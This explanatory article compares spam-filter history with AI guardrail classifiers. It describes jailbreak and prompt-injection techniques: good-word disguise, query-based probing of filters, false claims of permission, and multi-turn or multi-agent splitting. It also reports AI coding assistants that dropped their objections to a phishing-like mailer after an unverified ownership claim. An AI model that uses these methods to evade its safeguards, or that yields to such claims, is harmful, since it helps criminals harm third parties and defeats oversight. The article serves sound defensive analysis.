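# What the history of spam filtering predicts for jailbreak and prompt-injection classifiers

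## How spam filters and AI guardrails decide what to block

Spam filtering automatically sorts unwanted bulk email from legitimate email, which filter builders call ham. It was one of the first uses of machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones, against opponents who made money whenever the classifier was wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now run alongside guardrail classifiers, which also face opponents. A guardrail classifier is a separate automated system that reads a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as harmful or manipulated. Its opponents want things like help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Spammers and filter builders have been fighting for more than twenty years, so the history of their contest may help predict how the newer one will go.

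The earliest spam filters blocked servers known for sending spam and messages that contained suspicious phrases, according to a history by the online news outlet 150sec. One of them, SpamAssassin, checked each email against hundreds of hand-written rules and raised its score for every match. Spammers beat such rules within days by misspelling words and switching addresses. In August 2002, the programmer Paul Graham proposed in the essay "A Plan for Spam" that a filter should instead learn from each user's own mail which words went with spam. His prototype learned from about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones, though spammers had not yet adapted to filters of this kind.

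### How a statistical spam filter scores a message

A statistical filter first turns a message into features, simple facts a program can check, usually whether a given word occurs. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek built two filters from 500,000 messages that volunteers among Hotmail's users had labelled before May 2004. They counted words in the subject and body, added some facts from the headers, and dropped anything that occurred fewer than ten times, which left just under 290,000 features.

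One of the two filters used naive Bayes, then the most popular method. It starts from how common spam is in general and adjusts the odds for each feature of the message:

$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{ham}\mid X)} = \frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ham})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(X_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid \text{ham})}$$

Here X stands for all the features and Xᵢ for one of them. P(spam) is the base rate, the share of all mail that is spam. The filter estimates the other probabilities by counting how often each feature appears in labelled spam and in labelled ham. The method is "naive" because it multiplies the ratios as if words occurred independently within each class. Words in real language aren't independent ("Las" makes "Vegas" far more likely), but the assumption lets the filter learn about each word separately, which is fast and needs little data.

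Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{ham}\mid X)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ham})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(X_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid \text{ham})}$$

Each feature now has a weight, positive if it is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ham. The filter adds the weights and blocks the message if the total, the log odds, exceeds a threshold.

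Suppose, for example, that half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and that a message contains three informative words. "Mortgage" is eight times as common in spam as in ham, "free" is five times as common in spam, and "meeting" is five times as common in ham. With natural logarithms, the weights are +2.08, +1.61 and −1.61. They sum to 2.08, or odds of 8 to 1 that the message is spam, ignoring the small contributions of absent words. A filter that blocks at 4 to 1 would stop this message, but one that blocks at 9 to 1 would deliver it. Without "meeting", the odds would be 40 to 1, and both filters would stop it.

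Lowd and Meek's other filter used logistic regression, which they call a maximum entropy model. Like naive Bayes, it adds up the weights of a message's features and compares the sum with a threshold. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight from that word's counts alone, while logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to separate the labelled spam from the labelled ham as well as possible. Two words that always appear together therefore share the weight that naive Bayes would give to each in full. On the Hotmail data, logistic regression let through 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes at the same rate of wrongly blocked mail.

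The owner of a filter chooses which mistakes it makes by setting its threshold. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that a classifier wrongly blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful or unwanted items that it lets through. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate email. Reducing both error rates at once takes better features or better weights. To compare their filters fairly, Lowd and Meek fixed the false positive rate at 10%, which sounds too high for practical use. They attributed the rate partly to unreliable labels, since users mislabel messages by accident or malice and disagree about what counts as spam.

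SpamBayes, an open-source filter that grew out of Graham's essay, used two thresholds instead of one. According to 150sec, messages that scored between them went into an "unsure" folder for the user to review. Current guardrails use a very similar approach.

### Inside a guardrail

Hotmail could ask its users to label half a million messages, but no company has that many labelled requests for chemical weapons, so Anthropic, the developer of Claude, generates examples from written rules. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the process, which starts with a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. For instance, the constitution permits recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. Claude then helps generate many synthetic requests and replies, both permitted and forbidden. The developers translate these into other languages and rewrite them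 in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that bypass a model's safeguards to get help it should refuse. They add a fixed set of harmless queries and train two classifiers, one for the model's inputs and one for its outputs.

If a classifier blocks too much or too little, its developers can revise the rules used to produce its training data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a case in which staff rewrote the rules, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier.

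When the developers tested the 2025 system on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic reported that the classifiers required 23.7% more computation. It also reported a 0.38% increase in refusals, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in that design, which is that a request and a reply can each look harmless when judged alone, even when the exchange as a whole is plainly harmful. It replaces the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the reply as the model produces it, taking the request into account. Testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. But the new classifier ran on every exchange and used 50% more compute than the two it replaced.

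To bring the cost down, the team put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the expensive one. In the final version the cheap classifier is a linear probe. As a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the total into a probability of harm:

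$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi + b)$$

Here ψ is the list of activations, W the weights, b the constant, and σ the S-shaped function that turns log odds into a probability. This is logistic regression, which the better of the two Hotmail filters also used. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model.

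Scoring a reply while the model is still writing it creates a problem that email filters did not have. One flag cuts off the rest of the reply, so a single odd token could ruin a harmless answer. To make the probe respond only to sustained evidence of harm, the team averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time during training, and the system keeps a running average in use.

When the probe's score passes its threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the purpose. The system then combines the two log-odds scores and compares the result with a threshold:

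$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination did better than either part because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe can also flag more readily, because its false positives use some extra computation but don't cause refusals. Similarly, a message in the SpamBayes "unsure" folder was not yet lost. Over one month, the probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

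Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Running cost (old pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found, and attempts | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier (production version) | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

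The production version therefore uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier does. Its 3.5 figure is a percentage of the compute used by the old safeguards. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% of the compute used to run the language model itself.

The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a "shadow" deployment, in which classifiers score real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic presents it as the rate of refusing harmless queries, which is a little generous because the figure covers all the queries the system would have refused, some of which may have been harmful. Anthropic also describes it as an 87% drop from 0.38% in 2025. That is a little generous too, since the old design, as rebuilt for the newer tests, refused only 0.073%. The rate is still impressively low, because the false positive rate can hardly be higher than the total.

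There is less evidence on missed attacks. A "serious weakness" in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the production version and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests. The counts show that the old design was the weakest, but the other designs had one and two discoveries, a difference too small to rank them. The false negative rate in ordinary use is unknown because a successful jailbreak does not set off the classifier.

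The probe therefore does the same arithmetic as a spam filter, but on very different features. A spammer could add any word the filter associated with legitimate mail directly to a message. A chatbot user affects the activations only indirectly, and Anthropic argues that this makes the probe harder to fool. The second-stage classifier is itself a language model, which processes words in order and in context instead of counting them individually. Only testing can show how much protection these differences provide, so the spam results shouldn't be assumed to apply to AI guardrails.

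### The layers around the classifier

Anthropic uses this design commercially. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released that June, says that for cybersecurity, a probe checks all traffic and a language-model classifier checks whatever the probe flags. In most products, flagged requests fall back to a less capable model. Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the safety margin. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic still offers one underlying model under two names. Fable is open to everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations with a legitimate need can apply for access to Mythos.

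Classifiers are only part of the defence. Anthropic's account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards lists three other layers: access controls, safety training of the model itself, and offline monitoring. A safety-trained model will often refuse a dangerous request without a classifier. A company can also act against accounts, and Anthropic suggested in 2025 that it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigate them. Email providers did this more crudely with lists of blocked servers. Reviewing logs later can reveal patterns that don't show in any single exchange. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, describes a 30-day retention window meant to catch new attacks and abuse spread over many requests.

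OpenAI layers its defences in much the same way. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026), an outside organisation, assessed several versions of one OpenAI model with different safeguards switched on. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one test of biological misuse, while every version with full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. A guardrail had been masking a gap in the model's own training, which a test of the finished product would not have revealed.

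### Who is attacking whom

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the limits that the developer has put on the model. Prompt injection comes from a third party, who hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or web page, to make it act against the user's interests. For example, a stranger could send an email containing hidden instructions to someone who uses an assistant to summarise their inbox.

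Developers now measure jailbreaks and prompt injection separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives each its own heading under robustness, and Anthropic tests prompt injection as a risk of agents, which are systems that use tools and act for a user. The terms have been used more loosely in the past. For example, Anthropic counted prompt injection among the techniques people used to jailbreak its 2025 demonstration. The distinction matters when comparing either attack with email spam, because prompt injection is much closer to spam. In both, a stranger sends something unwelcome that harms the recipient, who then has every reason to report what the filter missed. A jailbreaker is both sender and recipient, and so learns at once whether the attempt worked and has no reason to report a success unless someone pays for reports. The results for Constitutional Classifiers++ concern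 jailbreaks and are not evidence about prompt injection.

### Changing the message or changing the filter

Attacks on classifiers also differ in what they alter. Evasion changes the message so that the existing filter passes it, while poisoning corrupts the filter's training data so that it later makes errors that suit the attacker. 150sec compares a Bayesian filter to a tally sheet, with a mark for every word on the spam side or the ham side. Evasion means picking words that already score well on the sheet, and poisoning means getting false marks added to it. Retraining on fresh examples is a natural response to evasion, but it is also how poisoned examples enter the training data.

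Guardrails trained on synthetic data give outsiders less to corrupt than Hotmail's volunteer labels did, but outside findings still shape later versions. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic trained a new classifier in response to a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported.

The history of spam filtering supports four predictions about guardrail classifiers. First, attackers will disguise bad requests with innocent content, as spammers did in the good-word attack, which adds content typical of legitimate messages to spam so that the filter passes it. Second, they will test classifiers to learn what gets through. A passive attacker can only guess what the filter will allow, but an active attacker sends tests and learns from the results, and a chatbot's refusal gives them a result within seconds. Third, they will try to corrupt the feedback loop, in which reports and caught examples from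 live use become training data for the classifier's next version. Fourth, they will wear defenders down with false alarms and constant repairs until the people who run the filter loosen it or its users switch it off.

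## Good-word attacks: hiding a bad request among innocent content

Spammers can beat a filter that adds up word weights by adding words with negative weights. Suppose a filter gives "cheap" a weight of 1.0 and "mortgage" a weight of 1.5, and blocks any message that scores more than 1.0. A message with both words scores 2.5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds two words weighted −1.0 each, the score drops to 0.5 and the message gets through. The recipient can still read the offer of a cheap mortgage.

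The hard part for the spammer is working out which words have negative weights. Lowd and Meek measured how well a passive attacker could guess them, using the same two Hotmail filters with the false positive rate again fixed at 10%. They rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through, so the typical weight of the words on a list shows how many of them a spammer would need.

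The simplest attack added random dictionary words, which made messages look more like spam. Most email was already spam by then, and so many spammers were padding their messages with random words that the average dictionary word had become a weak sign of spam. Lowd and Meek then tried the most common words in four collections of ordinary English. These helped, but a spammer would have needed 845 to 2,110 of them, which is a lot to add to an advert.

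The best attack also used a public archive of recent spam. It picked words that were frequent in ordinary English but rare in the archive, which is close to how naive Bayes calculates its weights in the first place. The attacker was in effect building a rough copy of the filter from public data. With the right collection of English, this took only 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against logistic regression:

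| Source of ordinary English | Common words needed (naive Bayes / logistic regression) | Words common in English but rare in spam (naive Bayes / logistic regression) |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news, 1987 | 1,350 / 1,420 | 112 / 735 |
| Written British English | 1,920 / 2,110 | 133 / 305 |
| Spoken British English | 1,470 / 1,040 | 159 / 256 |
| Usenet discussion groups, 1992 | 898 / 845 | 257 / 149 |

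The best list against one filter was the worst against the other, so a spammer who didn't know which filter a provider used couldn't count on the lowest word counts. But the list from spoken English would have beaten either filter with 256 words or fewer. Lowd and Meek estimated these figures from the filters' weights rather than by sending messages. The estimates may also overstate how hard the filters were to fool, because a 10% false positive rate is very strict, and filters set to a more realistic 5% were easier to fool.

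### Good words that only the recipient knows

Paul Graham had already argued, in his December 2002 essay *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, that this kind of attack would fail. He wrote that spammers can get past a statistical filter only by using fewer bad words or more innocent ones. The most innocent words in anyone's mail relate to their friends, family, work and interests. These words differ from person to person, so a spammer who writes to millions of strangers can't guess them.

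Early experience mostly supported this. Graham reported in *So Far, So Good* that spammers were inserting random dictionary words and passages from books or news stories, but neither trick worked very well, and he was still catching over 99.7% of spam. Part of the reason, he explained in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, was that his filter scored only the 15 most significant words in a message, while one that counted every word would be easy to fool with a big block of random text. But in *More "spam of the future" lately?*, a 2003 thread on the SpamBayes mailing list, one user complained that messages made of nonsensical sentences and a link were getting past a trained filter with spam scores of 10% or less. The reply was that random words look strongly legitimate only by accident, so something else about the messages must have resembled that user's real mail.

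Graham's filter learned from one person's mail, while Lowd and Meek trained a single filter for everyone because each Hotmail user had labelled too few messages to train a personal one. A word list that gets spam past a shared filter works for every recipient.

AI guardrails are much more like the Hotmail filter, since one classifier usually screens requests from a very large number of users. Personalizing them for each user wouldn't help much against jailbreaks, because a guardrail that adapted to a jailbreaker's idea of normal requests would be learning from its attacker. An email user, by contrast, wants the filter to work and trains it honestly.

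### Judging a message by its worst part

Another defence is to stop good words from cancelling out bad ones. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, split each email into segments and trained a filter to treat the whole email as spam if any one segment was spam. If the filter gives segment j a probability pⱼ of being spam, the probability for the whole message is

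$$P(\text{spam}) = 1 - \prod_{j}(1 - p_j)$$

Suppose an advert scores 0.9 and a block of good words below it scores 0.01. The whole message then scores 1 − (0.1 × 0.99), or 0.901. Adding another thousand good words can push the block's score towards zero, but the message's score never falls below 0.9.

The results depended heavily on how the filter split the messages. Jorgensen and colleagues worked with 36,674 emails in date order, training on each batch and testing on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam, and set each filter's threshold so that 90% of what it blocked was spam. Ordinary logistic regression caught 98.6% of spam before the attack and 56.7% after it. Naive Bayes went from catching 98.4% to 50.0%, which suggests that nearly all of the disguised half got through. The best version of the new filter sorted each message's words into three groups (spammy,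 neutral and legitimate) and treated each group as a segment. Its detection rate fell only from 96.3% to 92.7%.

A simpler version split each message in half, on the theory that spammers put their good words at the top or the bottom. Its score fell to 67.3%, and to 50.6% when the attack scattered good words throughout the advert instead.

Both versions caught slightly less ordinary spam than logistic regression did. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried ignoring good words altogether, which was worse. The resulting filter was immune to the attack but never caught more than about 76% of spam, because a filter also needs evidence that a message is legitimate. None of the filters worked well against an attacker who knew exactly which words they used. Even the best one then caught only 74% of spam, and more than a fifth of what it blocked was legitimate.

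Anthropic's probe already does something similar. Its running average can flag a single stretch of a reply, so harmless text elsewhere shouldn't dilute a harmful passage. But judging a text by its worst part only works if some part looks bad by itself.

### Do guardrails rely on surface cues?

Outsiders can't look up which words a commercial guardrail treats as signs of an innocent prompt. The guardrail might still depend on superficial features of the text, and there is evidence that some do. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) compared guardrails based on language models with a random forest, a much older method in which many small decision trees vote. The random forest used only the individual words in each prompt, much as a 2004 spam filter did, and it was competitive on test prompts from the same sources as its training data. If individual words are enough to do well on such a test,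 a good score can't show that a more sophisticated classifier has learned anything deeper.

A guardrail's accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guardrail overall, correctly classified 91% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 34% of new ones, where random guessing would have scored 50%. Its accuracy barely changed when the researchers rewrote its instructions, and they suggested that it had learned general concepts of safety, but its low accuracy on new prompts is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

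The most careful test of this is Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026). Fomin trained linear probes, the type of classifier used in the first stage of Anthropic's system, on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts. Fomin held back one whole dataset at a time for testing, so that the probe had never seen anything from that source, whereas the usual method holds back some examples from every dataset.

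The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. With a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, AUC was 0.996 on the usual test and 0.912 on unseen datasets. This means the probe ranked about 9 in 100 pairs wrongly on unseen datasets, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 on the usual test. The gap between the two tests was 8 to 16.5 percentage points across four models. It also varied between datasets, with accuracy falling from 94.5% to 69.1% on one and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

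Fomin then looked for shortcuts, using a tool that breaks a model's activations into features people can interpret. A feature counted as a shortcut if its weight fell by more than half, or changed sign, when one particular dataset was left out of training. Such a feature partly reflects where a prompt came from, such as whether it is formatted like an office email, and this predicts the label when a dataset is all harmless or all malicious. By this definition, 28% of the 50 most influential features in the Llama model were shortcuts, and 44% in a Gemma model. Other reasonable cutoffs give shares from 14% to 56%.

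Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the drop. Removing the Llama model's shortcut features changed AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. The study also didn't include attackers who were trying to fool the classifier. It therefore shows that performance on familiar data is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar data. This finding is somewhat weaker than showing that guardrails have good words an attacker could find.

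Fomin's figures for existing products do suggest that disguised requests are harder to catch. LlamaGuard, a widely used open classifier from Meta, caught 97.4% of direct requests for harmful content but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. The comparison is somewhat unfair because LlamaGuard was trained mainly on direct requests. PromptGuard 2, another open guardrail, caught 48.5% of the jailbreaks. The large AI companies train their own classifiers on far more varied attacks, so these figures don't apply to them.

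### Claims of permission

Real attackers often don't disguise their requests. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs from hackers and fraudsters who had used AI coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Talos found no elaborate encoding. Users usually told the assistant that they had permission, saying that they owned the computers or that the work was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws.

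In one of the cases, an operator was using an assistant to build a bulk email system that sent fake "account update" messages to tens of millions of addresses to find out which ones still worked. The assistant at first objected that the recipients had no such accounts and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's own website. The assistant dropped its objection completely and offered an innocent explanation for the other companies' names on the files. Talos found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that the same website had harvested its users' address books.

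Claims like this didn't always work. Some assistants asked for a written contract or a link to the bug bounty's rules before testing a company's systems. But assistants were inconsistent. In one set of logs, an assistant required written authorisation before it would attack a live website, while in other sessions a short remark like "my own server" was enough.

This evidence has two limitations. Talos could only study people who had left their logs exposed by mistake, and more careful attackers may use cleverer methods. Talos also uses "guardrails" for safeguards of every kind, and the assistants' replies in the logs don't show whether a separate classifier was running or whether the model's own training had failed.

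Good words don't change what a spammer is selling. A careful human reader would ignore them and see an advert for cheap mortgages, so a better filter can in principle do the same. A claim of permission looks like a good-word attack, since the attacker adds text typical of legitimate requests. But it can't be ignored in this way, because if it is true, the right answer changes. Testing a company's defences, for example, is a crime unless the company has consented. Talos also found logs from someone who appeared to be a genuine researcher, working through a real bug bounty with a list of permitted targets. The assistant rightly helped produce more than 40 findings.

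The arithmetic of the spam filter shows why more training wouldn't solve this. Suppose that 90% of genuine security researchers mention that they have permission, and that 80% of criminals do too. The phrase then multiplies the odds that a request is legitimate by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A perfectly trained classifier would give the phrase very little weight, but it would still have to decide what to do with the request, as would a human expert who saw only the same text. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, Nick Biasini of Talos says the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do this work for a living. Telling the researchers from the criminals requires information from outside the conversation, such as a check on who the user is.

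Claims of authority succeed much less often when the rules don't depend on whether the claim is true. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) collected 4,371 attempts to trick an AI payment agent into sending money, from a public contest with $6,500 in prizes. Claims of authority were the most common type, with 1,609 attempts. Uchibeke then replayed the attacks against 14 models. When the agent's instructions listed exactly who could receive money, claims of authority succeeded in 5 of 18,885 trials with a single message and 13 of 17,666 with the attacker's full series of messages. Uchibeke's company sells a product for controlling such payments, but these figures are for models working without it. An agent with a fixed list of recipients doesn't need to work out whether a user is really the bank's manager, but a request for help with security testing rarely comes with such a list.

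### Spreading a request over a conversation

A spam email normally has to make its offer in one message, and the filter sees all of it before deciding. A chatbot user can ask for something in pieces, rephrase after a refusal, or lead up to a request gradually. Talos found attackers doing this across separate sessions and files. In the most organised case, the operators divided the work of breaking into networks among more than a dozen AI agents, each with a small task that looked innocent. Talos saw little or no sign that any safeguard had intervened. Judging a request by its worst part doesn't help here, because no part looks bad enough to block.

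Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from Cisco, tested 15 closed models with both single prompts and longer conversations. Attacks succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time with one prompt, depending on the model, and 7.89% to 88.30% of the time over several turns. Some examples:

| Model | Success with a single prompt | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
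| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 when attackers had one try, but was more than twice as easy to break in conversation. All three Amazon models showed the opposite pattern, and Conley and Chang don't explain why. The reason may be that the two tests used different sets of requests, with 2,006 single prompts per model but only about 97 conversations. Cisco also chose prompts that were likely to work, so its percentages don't estimate how often attacks succeed in real life.

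Cisco tested the models without any added filters, so the results show only how well the models' own training holds up, and all of these models are older than Claude Fable 5. The results still suggest that it matters how much of a conversation a classifier judges at once, because one that scores each message separately will miss a request that becomes harmful only over the whole conversation. Anthropic's exchange classifier and its later review of logs both partly address this. Early spam filters had no obvious equivalent of either because they didn't need one.

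Uchibeke's replays suggest that the extra danger of long conversations may come from a few techniques. At one of the contest's levels, replaying full conversations led to 113 forbidden payments, and 111 of them came from one group of 103 attempts that used forged receipts. Most other kinds of attack gained almost nothing from the extra messages. Because receipts can be forged, asking for proof only helps if someone can check it.

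### What disguise costs the attacker

In his original case for content filters, *A Plan for Spam*, Graham argued that spammers can get around any other barrier, but they have to deliver their message. If they bury the sales pitch or tone it down until it no longer sounds like one, he reasoned, fewer people should buy. Workbench, a blog that discussed the essay, likewise predicted that response rates would "drop considerably" if spammers had to use generic language. A sceptic replied that fewer than one recipient in a thousand responded to spam anyway, and doubted that a softer pitch would put those people off, but neither side had measurements.

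Spammers could probably lose some customers and still make a profit. Jorgensen and colleagues cite an estimate that a spammer selling a $50 product could make $25,000 with a response rate of just 0.001%, or 500 sales from 50 million messages. Even so, a disguise that halved the response rate would halve the income per delivered message, and the spammer could not make recipients better at reading garbled adverts.

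Jailbreaks used to have a similar drawback, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. A model working through a complicated disguise may give a worse answer than it would to a plain question. Earlier work on older models found losses ranging from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the jailbreak. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the tax on newer models. The Anthropic team applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and compared their scores with and without each jailbreak on five multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

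When jailbroken, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%. Even jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that encoded the question, because the stronger models could decode messages that the weaker ones couldn't. The comparison with spam fails most clearly here. Each new generation of models has been better at understanding disguised prompts, while the people who read disguised emails don't become more patient with garbled text from year to year.

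Some elaborate codes got past Anthropic's classifier 52% to 92% of the time, but the model lost about a third of its ability when they were used. Most of the other jailbreaks hardly ever got past the classifier, except for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that depends on repeatedly testing it. This attack evaded the classifier on 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful questions, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability. Prompts that evaded the classifier more thoroughly didn't reduce the quality of the answers any further. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers stop assuming, when they argue that a model is safe, that jailbreaks will make it less capable.

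Jailbreaks still reduce performance on some kinds of task. Across all the models, they lowered performance by 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that mainly required recall. In a preliminary experiment with a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost an average of 40%. The tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones, and all of the models came from one company. An attacker who disguises a request to a frontier model now loses very little answer quality when asking for a fact, but may still lose quite a lot when asking it to carry out a long project.

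## Probing the filter: what attackers learn from its verdicts

A spammer who could only guess at good words had to add 112 of them to get half of the blocked spam past Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter, but one who could test the filter needed as few as 29. Anyone could easily test a webmail provider's filter by opening an account, sending messages to it and seeing which ones reached the inbox, so each message was a query with a yes-or-no answer.

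To find words that help spam get past a filter, Lowd and Meek first built a message that the filter only just blocks. Adding a few words to such a message can get it through, and the spammer can then reuse those words. Sending thousands of copies of an advert that looks very much like spam, each with a few random words added, teaches the spammer very little because the filter blocks every copy.

### Finding good words by testing them

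The attacker starts with a legitimate message that the filter passes and a spam message that it blocks. They remove words from the legitimate message one at a time, then add the words of the spam one at a time, testing the result after every change. Since the message ends up as the spam, the verdict has to flip at some point, between two versions that differ by one word.

Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores more than 1.0, and its weights are 0.5 for "cheap", 0.4 for "mortgage" and 0.2 for "rates". After the attacker removes all the legitimate words, the message is empty and scores 0. Adding "cheap" raises the score to 0.5, "mortgage" raises it to 0.9, and "rates" raises it to 1.1, which the filter blocks. The attacker never sees these scores, but now knows that "cheap mortgage" passes and "cheap mortgage rates" doesn't.

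The simpler of the two attacks, First-N, then adds dictionary words to the barely blocked message, one at a time. If the message now passes, the added word must be good. For example, "meeting", with a weight of −0.4, lowers the score to 0.7, and "report", with a weight of −0.15, lowers it to 0.95, so both words go on the list. "Lunch", at −0.05, leaves the score at 1.05, so the attacker ignores it. The attack stops when it has found as many words as the spammer wants.

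First-N treats "meeting" and "report" as equally useful, although "meeting" is much stronger. The other attack, Best-N, ranks the good words by testing them against bad ones. It finds bad words by adding dictionary words to the message that barely passes and seeing which ones get it blocked. Suppose "free" is one of these, with a weight of 0.2. Adding it to the barely blocked message raises the score to 1.3. Adding "meeting" as well lowers the score to 0.9, which passes, but adding "report" instead lowers it only to 1.15, which is still blocked. The attacker has learned that "meeting" is the stronger word without seeing any scores.

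Each bad word can split the list of good words into stronger and weaker ones in this way. If there are more strong words than the N the spammer needs, the attack discards the weak ones. If there are too few, it keeps all the strong ones and looks for the rest among the weak ones. It stops when it has the best N words, or when ten bad words in a row haven't narrowed the list.

Both attacks can fail. If the word that flipped the verdict has a very large weight, the "barely blocked" message may be far over the threshold, and no single good word will get it past the filter. Lowd and Meek found this was rare, and the attacker can start again with two different messages.

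### The price of a better word list

Lowd and Meek ran each attack 100 times against each filter, using a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table shows how many words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, and how many queries it took to find them:

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Logistic regression: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive attack | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
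| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Logistic regression was slightly harder than naive Bayes to beat by guessing words but much easier to beat by testing them, because it gave a few words very large weights. An attacker who only guesses is unlikely to find one of those words, but one who can test words against the filter can search for them. The best single word was worth −0.63 against logistic regression and −0.13 against naive Bayes, on a scale where a total of −1 gets the median blocked spam through.

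Lowd and Meek tried to fix this by retraining the logistic regression filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. They expected an even stronger penalty would make the filter less accurate when nobody was attacking.

Most of the benefit comes from the early queries. Against naive Bayes, First-N needs 53 fewer words than guessing and uses about 58 queries for each word saved. Best-N saves another 30 words, but uses nearly 2,000 queries for each. Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on how many inboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but thought even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protected only 1,000 accounts. Getting past the guardrail on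 a popular chatbot would justify a large number of queries.

### Beating a filter without copying it

These attacks find good words for spam in general. In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked the more basic question of how much an attacker has to learn about a classifier to get one particular message past it with few changes.

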